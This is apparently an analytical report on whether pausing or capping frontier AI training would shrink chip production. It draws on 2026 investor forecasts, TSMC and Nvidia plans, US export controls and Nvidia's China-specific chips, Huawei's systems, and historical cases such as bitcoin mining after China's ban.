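Some of the reasons investors gave for expecting spending to continue rested on doubts that companies would slow down much. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to slowing a car from 200 miles an hour to 195, because neither the companies nor the United States would want to fall behind. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, doubted that the rest of the industry would accept the current ranking of companies and slow down. If they are right, chip orders held up because nobody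 was going to slow down much, and we can't infer from that how a mandatory limit would affect orders.

Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause itself. The Los Angeles Times reported analysts' view that developers would train their next models more slowly but could go on serving customers with the current ones. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, thought that projects already under way would protect suppliers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment. She added that share prices in the sector assume a relentless pace of model development. Both can be true, because companies can finish the data centres they have started even if they become less willing to start new ones.

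Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X Management, argued that pacing wouldn't change investment in chips, power and infrastructure, and that it would help companies move from spending on construction to earning money from what they had already built. These claims conflict, because a company that concentrates on earning more from its existing data centres will probably order fewer chips for new ones, at least for a while.

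### Forecasts and orders after the essay

Companies' plans are better evidence than their executives' opinions, because a wrong plan costs them money. The table compares what the largest suppliers and buyers planned before and after 12 September. Nvidia's fiscal year 2028 ends in January 2028.

| | Before the essay | After the essay |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's expected sales growth in 2026 | Slightly over 40% (July) | 44% (October) |
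| TSMC's capital spending in 2026 | $60–64 billion | $60–64 billion |
| Nvidia's commitments to suppliers | $279 billion (July) | $390 billion (October) |
| Nvidia's expected sales growth in fiscal 2028 | About 70% | About 75% (November) |
| Amazon's capital spending in 2026 | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft's capital spending in 2026 | $175 billion | $170 billion |
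| Meta's capital spending in 2026 | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

TSMC published its new forecast on 15 October (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), about three weeks after OpenAI's second pause. Wei told investors that he saw no sign of AI demand slowing (Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, 2026). He said TSMC was being prudent in its planning for 2027 because of economic uncertainty and expensive components, which were hurting sales of consumer products such as phones (Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026).

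The unchanged budget for 2026 is weak evidence, because TSMC could hardly have cancelled much of the year's spending with less than three months left. Its plans for later years are more informative. In October it announced the new factory in Tainan, and it expected capacity for its newest, 2-nanometre process to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. It had also sent a team to assess sites in Texas. TSMC may have decided on the Tainan factory before the essay was published, but it still announced the factory a month afterwards.

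Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew by $111 billion in the three months to 25 October, mainly because it signed multi-year agreements for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia may have signed many of these agreements before the essay appeared, more than halfway through that period. But it published its higher sales forecast on 17 November, two months after the calls for a slowdown. It also told investors that demand still exceeded supply and that it might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

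Under these commitments, suppliers would keep delivering components even if a restriction cut Nvidia's sales. Of the $390 billion, $272 billion falls due by January 2028. If customers stopped buying before then, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it didn't need or renegotiate, and it would have a strong reason to lower its prices and find other buyers.

Nvidia also supports some of its customers' demand by guaranteeing up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Part of Nvidia's sales growth therefore depends on its willingness to guarantee AI companies' obligations. If a restriction weakened OpenAI's finances, Nvidia could lose the sales and also be liable for the Ohio guarantee.

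There is less direct evidence about the memory makers' plans. On 8 October Samsung forecast an operating profit of more than 100 trillion won for the third quarter, nearly nine times its profit a year earlier, according to The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026). But 74 of the quarter's 92 days had passed when Amodei published his essay, and Samsung would have agreed many of its sales well before delivering the memory. Nvidia's long-term agreements are a better sign that memory makers could still find buyers for future output.

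The four cloud companies' combined spending plans for 2026 changed little between July and October, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The companies had raised those plans by roughly $80 billion between January and July, so the increases stopped at about the time of the essay. A simpler explanation than the essay is that the year was nearly over. By the end of September the companies had already spent more than $515 billion, about 70 per cent of the total, and they had ordered much of the rest long before.

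Alphabet and Meta continued to expand their spending plans for later years. Alphabet said it would invest significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion, to $825 billion, in October. Neither would have had much reason to do this if it expected the slowdown to leave it with spare computing power.

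### Why companies might defer some spending

Worries that the AI market was overheating resurfaced in November. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, traced them to delays in building data centres, difficulty getting power and permits, and the possibility that companies would defer hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending. Chip suppliers would lose orders they could not replace if the calls for a slowdown had caused the deferrals, whereas buyers waiting for power or permits would still want the chips but have nowhere to install them yet.

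Microsoft is the clearest case of a spending cut that can be explained without a training pause. According to Fitzgerald, it cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion, or about 3 per cent, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. It had no obvious shortage of customers, since revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose by 48 per cent in the third quarter. It was not short of money either, as it had $18.6 billion left after its capital spending.

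Financing was a more serious problem at other companies. Google, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling new shares, and Meta was considering raising $95 billion. The four largest spenders lost a combined $900 billion of market value on 29 October, after reporting their results. Oracle's shares rose almost 11 per cent when it announced it would limit its use of outside finance.

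Shareholders had their own reasons for asking companies to spend less. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026) quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, as saying that investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". Meta's shares fell by 6.1 per cent on 22 October, the day after it disclosed its new commitments. Rising interest rates and slower revenue growth at Anthropic also worried investors. Investors sold shares in the chipmakers' customers in October because those companies were buying so much, after selling chipmakers' shares in September over concerns that the same customers might buy too little.

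Rental prices for computing help to distinguish these explanations. If AI companies needed fewer chips because they had slowed their research, data centre owners would have to lower rents to fill their existing space. If construction was late, customers would compete for finished space and rents would rise. Anthropic was paying well above its long-term rates for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and Google still had more demand for its data centres than it could meet at the end of October. Both facts suggest a shortage of capacity, although most of Anthropic's spending that quarter came before the essay.

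A training restriction could also reduce chip demand by making it harder for companies to raise money. When Alphabet's share price fell by 13 per cent in one day, the company had to sell 15 per cent more new shares to raise the same $85 billion. A binding restriction could also push share prices down if investors concluded that AI would earn less. Companies that depend on new shares and debt might then order fewer chips even while their data centres were still full. There is no sign that the 2026 pauses affected Alphabet in this way. Business Standard attributed the fall in its shares to heavy spending and weaker growth in search revenue, and the company still planned to spend more.

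### How large an effect the pauses could have had

Even a complete shutdown at OpenAI would have been hard to detect in suppliers' results if it had lasted only two weeks. If OpenAI used 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, the top of the earlier estimate,

share of a year's computing = 15% × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.6%

The pause in August removed less than this, because it covered only one kind of training and OpenAI could use the chips for other work. By comparison, Nvidia allows for an error of plus or minus 3 per cent when it forecasts next-quarter sales. OpenAI's second pause was broader and had no fixed end date, but suppliers would still have expected the company to need its chips again once it had better safeguards.

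In September 2026, suppliers had little reason to expect a lasting restriction, though fear of one could in principle have mattered more than the idle chips. President Trump called the fear that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and defended light regulation, and Amodei himself had ruled out a halt to training.

Amodei (2026) was more explicit on 30 November, calling pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. A supplier that had worried about a general halt in September would have had less reason to after reading this.

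Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for the much stronger measure of pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the slowdown would have to last many years to make the risks very small. On the earlier estimates, halting all capability research would remove about a third of the planned use of AI chips, and a slowdown that long would last longer than TSMC needs to build a factory.

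## Did US export controls shrink chip production or redirect it?

US export controls redirected far more AI chip production than they removed. Nvidia lost sales in China and wrote off inventory, but its total sales kept rising because other customers wanted the factory capacity. In China, the controls gave companies a reason to make their own chips and to spend more on the networks that connect them.

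### How the 2022 rule slowed links without slowing chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, with the intention of refusing most applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 on this measure:

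performance score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion and has 600 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth, so it narrowly met both conditions.

The rule covered only chips that met both the arithmetic and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing the links alone. It made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which were an A100 and an H100 with their links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, chips altered this way performed almost identically to the originals in real AI applications, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

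The export controls did slow some kinds of work. Within a server, an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second in one direction, while an H800 can send only 200. Tensor parallelism requires a 470-megabyte exchange in each layer of Llama, which takes at least 2.4 milliseconds on H800s, compared with 1.0 on H100s. Connections between servers use separate network cards, which Nvidia didn't have to slow down.

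Each H800 that Nvidia made instead of an H100 added the same computing power to the world's total but 56 per cent less scale-up bandwidth. So for about a year, the controls held back interconnect bandwidth but barely affected the number of chips.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Commerce Department believed that the altered chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 the department dropped link bandwidth from the test, so a chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

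A chip scoring 1,600 or more also needed an export licence if its score divided by its area in square millimetres was at least 5.92, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). Officials wanted to stop companies from combining several small chips to match a large one. For example, a chip of 200 square millimetres that scores 4,000 is under the main limit, but it would still need a licence because its score per square millimetre is 20.

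The department also created a lower tier for somewhat weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the tier.

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic throughput, but Nvidia gave it the H100's full link bandwidth, which the export controls no longer restricted. The last column of the table uses the same ratio as the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips, calculated from one-way bandwidth.

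| Chip | Performance score | Link bandwidth, both directions (gigabytes per second) | Bandwidth ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 960 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 640 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 455 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 400 | 200 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 3,040 |

Nvidia responded to US export controls by reducing only the specifications they limited. When the rules limited interconnect bandwidth, it sold Chinese customers chips that computed quickly but had slow interconnects. After a later limit on computing performance, it sold them the H20, a slower chip with fast interconnects. The H20 turned out to be well suited to inference, which depends heavily on memory and interconnects.

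The 2023 rule covered more than data-centre chips. Mui's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reproduces Nvidia's list of affected products, which included the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The department also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China.

### Memory, the H200 and rented computing

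In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of standalone HBM through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Chinese designers could no longer legally buy the memory they needed from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, regardless of which processors they had. In April 2025 the department began requiring licences for the H20. It relented that summer, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

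President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) called for case-by-case review of applications for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It capped shipments of each chip to China at half of what the exporter had shipped to customers in the United States.

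The exporter also had to certify that its Chinese orders would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. This condition would have little purpose if TSMC had idle production lines. American officials evidently thought that making a chip for China could mean making one fewer for an American buyer, which also implies that someone else would buy a chip withheld from China.

The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Few of them seem to have been used in China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that approved buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

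By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China that month. The chips in Hong Kong can together do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 150,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. TSMC had already made them and nobody was using them, so in this case trade restrictions reduced the use of chips without reducing production or redirecting the chips to anyone else.

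On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a larger gap, which had let Chinese companies legally rent restricted chips in other countries. The department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

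Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

### Nvidia's and TSMC's total sales

Nvidia's annual reports show how its sales changed during the first years of the controls. Its fiscal years end in January, so the 2022 controls began late in fiscal 2023.

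| Fiscal year | Total sales ($ billion) | Sales to China and Hong Kong ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% |

Nvidia sold more than twice as much in China in fiscal 2025 as before the controls. China's share of Nvidia's sales still halved, because sales everywhere else grew almost sixfold, from $19.8 billion to $113.4 billion. Nvidia assigned these sales by billing address, so chips that a Singaporean company bought and then rented or smuggled to a Chinese company count as sales outside China. The figures also include chips for games and cars.

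Sales rose under the controls, but they might have risen faster without them. But an extra Chinese order would have added to world production only if suppliers had spare capacity to fill it. For most of the time from late 2024 to the end of 2025, they had almost no spare packaging capacity or almost no spare HBM, so the order would mostly have displaced someone else's.

TSMC's sales in dollars fell by about 9 per cent in 2023, the first full year of the controls. Demand for phones and computers was weak that year, and AI chips were still a small part of TSMC's business. Sales then grew by 30 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, and TSMC forecasts growth of 44 per cent for 2026.

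The H20 restriction of April 2025 left Nvidia with chips it couldn't sell. China had once provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, and the company first estimated its losses on H20 stock and purchase commitments at $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). It eventually booked a smaller loss of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, because it could reuse some of the materials. The next quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

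Nvidia could redirect only some of the finished stock, because few customers who could buy faster chips wanted one with 15 per cent of the H100's speed. It could redirect future production much more easily. By early 2026 its quarterly revenue was 73 per cent higher than a year before, and almost none of it came from data centres in China.

Smaller suppliers had more trouble replacing their Chinese customers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers' shares underperformed the market by a combined $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The economists found no sign that the suppliers made up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. But the study covered many industries, few of which had as many waiting buyers as AI chips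 did. The contrast suggests that Nvidia escaped lasting damage because demand for its chips exceeded supply, which might not have been true in another industry or year.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10 to 13 per cent of Nvidia's annual sales at the latest quarterly rate, and a smaller share if sales keep growing. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the backlog of orders would prevent any effect on revenue.

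For Kress to be right about the higher figure, orders would have to exceed capacity by about 15 per cent, which fits the earlier estimate that orders were 1.1 to 1.5 times capacity in mid-2026. But she spoke the day after the department released the rule, and had good reason to reassure investors. By then, at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, and banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If the backlog is as long as Kress claims, those servers should soon go to other buyers.

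### What Chinese factories can make

Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips, which were slower and had worse software, until the controls meant they couldn't count on getting foreign ones. Huawei became the main alternative to Nvidia. Its leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two processors in one package and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little less than Nvidia's H100.

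Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies it made about 300,000 in 2025. Even if Huawei met its 2026 target, that year's 910Cs would together have less computing power than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

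SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. It prints the finest patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects. About 40 per cent of Huawei's 910C processors reportedly worked in early 2025, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

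Some of the chips counted as Chinese came from Taiwan's TSMC. Before the end of 2024, TSMC reportedly made more than two million processors for Huawei unknowingly, because an intermediary had placed the orders. Before accounting for defects, that is enough for a million 910Cs, more than Huawei seems to have made in 2025. The Commerce Department has since tightened its checks on chip factories' customers twice, most recently in November 2026, and TSMC can use the capacity for other customers.

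Memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule, and Chinese suppliers have been trying to replace those imports. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, aimed to mass-produce in 2026 a version of HBM that its Korean rivals had introduced in 2022. Huawei announced that its next chips, the Ascend 950 series, would use HBM of its own design.

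The controls have probably increased investment in Chinese factories. The industry association SEMI expected China to spend about $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than half as much as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Most of this capacity is for older kinds of chips, and China had wanted its own semiconductor industry long before the 2022 controls. But the controls guaranteed Chinese companies a market for AI chips by restricting what customers could buy from Nvidia.

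The controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they reduce how many advanced chips each dollar of investment produces. So world output of AI chips could end up higher or lower. For now the difference is small, because TSMC makes so many more of these chips than Chinese manufacturers do.

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials allowed H200 sales to China partly because they thought access to a good American chip might slow China's efforts to make its own. The Chinese government apparently expected the same effect, since it kept most of the chips out.

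### Replacing fast chips with more chips and optical links

Huawei responded to having weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks in one scale-up network. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the equivalent American system at the time.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
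| 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (terabytes per second) | 65 | 150 | 2.3 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 560 | 3.9 |

Nvidia's system uses copper cables for its scale-up links because all 72 GPUs are in one rack and signals travel only a metre or two. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, so it uses optical fibre and nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, about 18 per accelerator. Nvidia avoids transceivers inside a rack partly because they use power and fail more often than copper cables.

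CloudMatrix needs about 2.3 times as much power for each operation. This is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere because China has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. CloudMatrix also needs over three times as many accelerators for the same computing power, so the design makes sense only if Huawei can get enough processors and memory.

CloudMatrix has about 40 per cent more scale-up bandwidth per unit of compute than Nvidia's system. Export controls on processors therefore increased demand for interconnects in China, where suppliers of optical parts face fewer restrictions than chipmakers and already sell to much of the world. Huawei has since announced 2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for the Ascend 950, about two and a half times the 910C's, and a system joining 8,192 of the new chips.

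When a rule limits one input, engineers spend more on the others. This weakens the idea that restricting frontier AI training will slow the growth of both chip production and interconnect bandwidth.

### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek had the opposite problem when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which are fast chips with slow links. It therefore trained the model without tensor parallelism, which requires large data exchanges between chips within every layer.

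It relied on expert parallelism instead, and traffic between the eight servers that held the experts had to cross scale-out links that ran at 50 gigabytes per second. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the network would have to carry eight copies of the token.

DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A GPU sent one copy to each server over the scale-out network, and the faster links inside the server passed it on to the right chips. Suppose a GPU handles 4,096 tokens and each takes up about 7.2 kilobytes, as in DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers:

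eight servers: 8 × 4,096 × 7.2 kilobytes ≈ 235 megabytes, or 4.7 milliseconds

four servers: 4 × 4,096 × 7.2 kilobytes ≈ 117 megabytes, or 2.3 milliseconds

Even so, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek reordered the work so that each GPU could process one group of tokens while it exchanged data for another. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every GPU for communication. Faster links, or network hardware that managed the traffic itself, would have freed up to 15 per cent of each GPU's processing units for arithmetic.

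DeepSeek would have wanted some of these savings anyway, because its scale-out links were normal and sending each token to fewer servers also saves time on an H100. Its methods soon became public, so unrestricted developers could adopt them. The 2022 bandwidth limit may therefore have slightly reduced the need for bandwidth everywhere, though cheaper training can also encourage companies to train more models.

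Clever engineering did not make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has named the export controls as his company's main obstacle.

### Do chips go to whoever pays most?

Critics of chip controls argue that AI chips, like other capital, will move to wherever they earn the most. On this view, a ban works like a tax, raising the price of chips in China. That makes smuggling more profitable, and governments have to work harder every year to maintain the price gap. Buyers can also rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. Cheap electricity can also offset the higher power use of less efficient chips. CloudMatrix would cost no more to run than Nvidia's hardware if its power cost less than about 43 per cent of what Nvidia's customers pay.

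Defenders reply that AI chips, unlike ordinary commodities, come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, Nvidia sells most data-centre GPUs, and ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. A government can therefore control enough of the chips for long enough to matter, even if some get through. Sanctions on Russian oil, for example, leaked badly but still forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price in 2024 and 2025. Defenders also expect the advantage to last, because after 23 years of trying, China's leading lithography company had still not produced a machine as good as the ones SMIC imports. They estimate that a new control on chips takes about two years to affect Chinese AI models, and that one on chipmaking machines takes about five.

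The critics respond that five years may be too late if powerful AI arrives soon, and that Chinese investment could overcome the obstacles over a decade or more. But one of their stronger arguments, that Chinese companies could rent chips instead of owning them, has weakened. Even before November 2026, renting was an imperfect substitute because Chinese companies had to find capacity that larger buyers hadn't already reserved, and a government could cut off their access to it.

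The best figures on leakage suggest that nearly half of China's AI computing came through channels that the controls were meant to close or had left open. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that 24 per cent came from data centres abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. But the big American companies were buying far more, and Chinese companies were short of computing capacity. Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal for capacity in Indonesia after the November rule, and Zhipu AI's next model may be months late. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans.

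Critics and defenders of the controls disagree about where chips go, but both assume that TSMC sells whatever it makes. Production would hardly change whether Chinese money stays in the market through smuggling and renting, as critics argue, or American companies get the chips instead, as defenders argue.

### What carries over to a cap on training

The November 2026 rule is close enough in size to a cap on final training runs to be a useful comparison. Jefferies put the possible loss from the rule at 10 to 13 per cent of Nvidia's current sales, and a cap would remove about 5 to 12 per cent of first-year orders for AI chips if other demand stayed the same. If Nvidia's backlog makes up for the loss of its Chinese customers in 2027, it could probably make up for the orders lost to such a cap too. If Nvidia misses its forecasts, the backlog was smaller than it seemed.

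A cap would, however, remove some of the demand that made up for Nvidia's lost sales to China. Under export controls, an American company could buy a chip meant for China and use it for anything, including a larger frontier training run. Under a cap that covered every developer, customers who wanted chips for those runs would stop buying them too, and the chips would have to go to buyers with other uses. But a cap would leave suppliers with fewer products they couldn't sell. Nvidia lost billions on the H20 because it had designed the chip for one country, whereas the chips in a frontier training cluster can be switched to serving customers the next day.

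The controls are very weak evidence of how restricting training would affect investment. They left most of the world's demand untouched during a boom, and suppliers could expect American orders to grow by more than they lost in China, so TSMC had no reason to lower its forecast for 2030. A lasting restriction on training would apply to the companies whose growth that forecast depends on, and their investors might also expect less revenue from inference.

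A worldwide cap on training wouldn't push countries to replace imported chips as China is doing, because a Chinese developer under the cap would gain nothing by training on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. A cap adopted only by the United States and its allies could have that effect if they enforced it by withholding chips from countries that refused to join. Those countries would then want their own chip factories, as China does.

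Companies would also design around a training cap, as Nvidia designed around the limits of 2022 and 2023. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the H800 and four years to restrict rented computing. The November rule already resembles a training limit for Chinese companies. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a fortieth of a 10²⁶ cap. The department counts linked data centres together to stop customers from splitting their work among several sites. It also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. A training cap would need similar provisions, and each exemption would give companies another use for their chips.

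## What happened when other industries lost a major customer or were restricted?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked in 2023 for technologies that had stopped improving for a while and then jumped ahead, as the overhang argument predicts for AI after a pause. He found no good example. He suggested that one reason is that a pause reduces demand for a technology's inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly. His data don't show whether this is right, because they cover the technologies but not their suppliers. The histories of suppliers that lost a large customer are more useful. Production usually fell unless other buyers wanted the product, in which case it moved or kept growing.

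### Heninger's search for overhang

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity made. AI Impacts' collection has 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. To count as overhang, a technology had to follow a steady trend, pause, and then grow quickly until it was back on the trend. Something external, such as a law or a war, had to cause the pause, and better inputs had to drive the later growth.

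The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. After a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, not quite reaching the old trend before progress paused again.

The capacity of optical cables fits the pattern better, but the pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once when earlier generations had needed only one. Heninger also considered American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. He couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly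 become much cheaper.

Heninger gave three possible reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary bans tend to be extended or to leave other restrictions behind, bans scare off investors and skilled workers, and the paused industry buys less from its suppliers. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so he expected regulation of AI to slow progress in both types of chip.

That last argument depends on how much of the market the rule removes. Heninger was considering a worldwide five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. He also pointed out that very fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving when the speed record attempts stopped. A cap on final training runs that left inference and experiments alone would fall between these two cases, removing less than a tenth of AI chip use.

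Heninger's method would probably have missed a case like AI. He looked at several hundred graphs, but a graph is informative only if something outside the technology stopped progress and the restriction later ended. He discusses two such cases in detail, and one of them lacks the cost data he needed. Even if half of all such pauses led to rapid catch-up, the chance of finding no example among three would be one in eight. He also saw many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't report how many had outside causes. His search is good evidence that overhang has few historical precedents, but much weaker evidence that AI wouldn't have an overhang.

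### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to compete for new bitcoins, which go to whoever adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public record. In June 2021 the Chinese government banned mining. China was then the largest mining country, so the ban removed a large part of the demand for these chips, at least for a time.

The network's total computing power, called the hashrate, fell by more than half, from a peak of about 180 exahashes (180 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second in May to a low in July that Mellor (2021) put at 85. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives 57 for a single day in late June. The hashrate had almost recovered by 9 December, when it was 175 (Mellor), and it reached a new high of 248 in February 2022 (Cambridge).

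Estimates of China's share of bitcoin mining just before the ban vary. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) puts it at 44 per cent in May, down from 75 per cent in 2019, South China Morning Post gives 34 per cent for June, and Mellor's figure is about two thirds. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the share was falling sharply before the crackdown. If China had held only 44 per cent, the ban alone couldn't have cut the hashrate by more than half. Either its real share was higher, or miners elsewhere also switched off machines because the price of bitcoin had dropped.

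Miners shipped their machines abroad in containers. The United States' share of the hashrate rose from 16.8 per cent in April to 35.4 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, according to Rauchs. Some miners stayed in China and hid. China's reported share was zero in July and August, then 22 per cent in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built that many secret sites in a month. They think it more likely that miners had been disguising their locations with foreign internet addresses and became less careful about it.

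Production of mining chips rose. Canaan, a Chinese designer of mining machines, sold 6.7 million terahashes per second of computing power in the third quarter of 2021 and a record 7.7 million in the fourth (Canaan, 2022). Its sales were about 80 per cent higher in the second half of the year than in the first. Customers' advance payments tripled over the year, and the company raised its research spending by 138 per cent. New customers, including its first in Malaysia, the Emirates, Argentina and Peru, bought 41 per cent of the computing power it sold in the fourth quarter (ChainCatcher).

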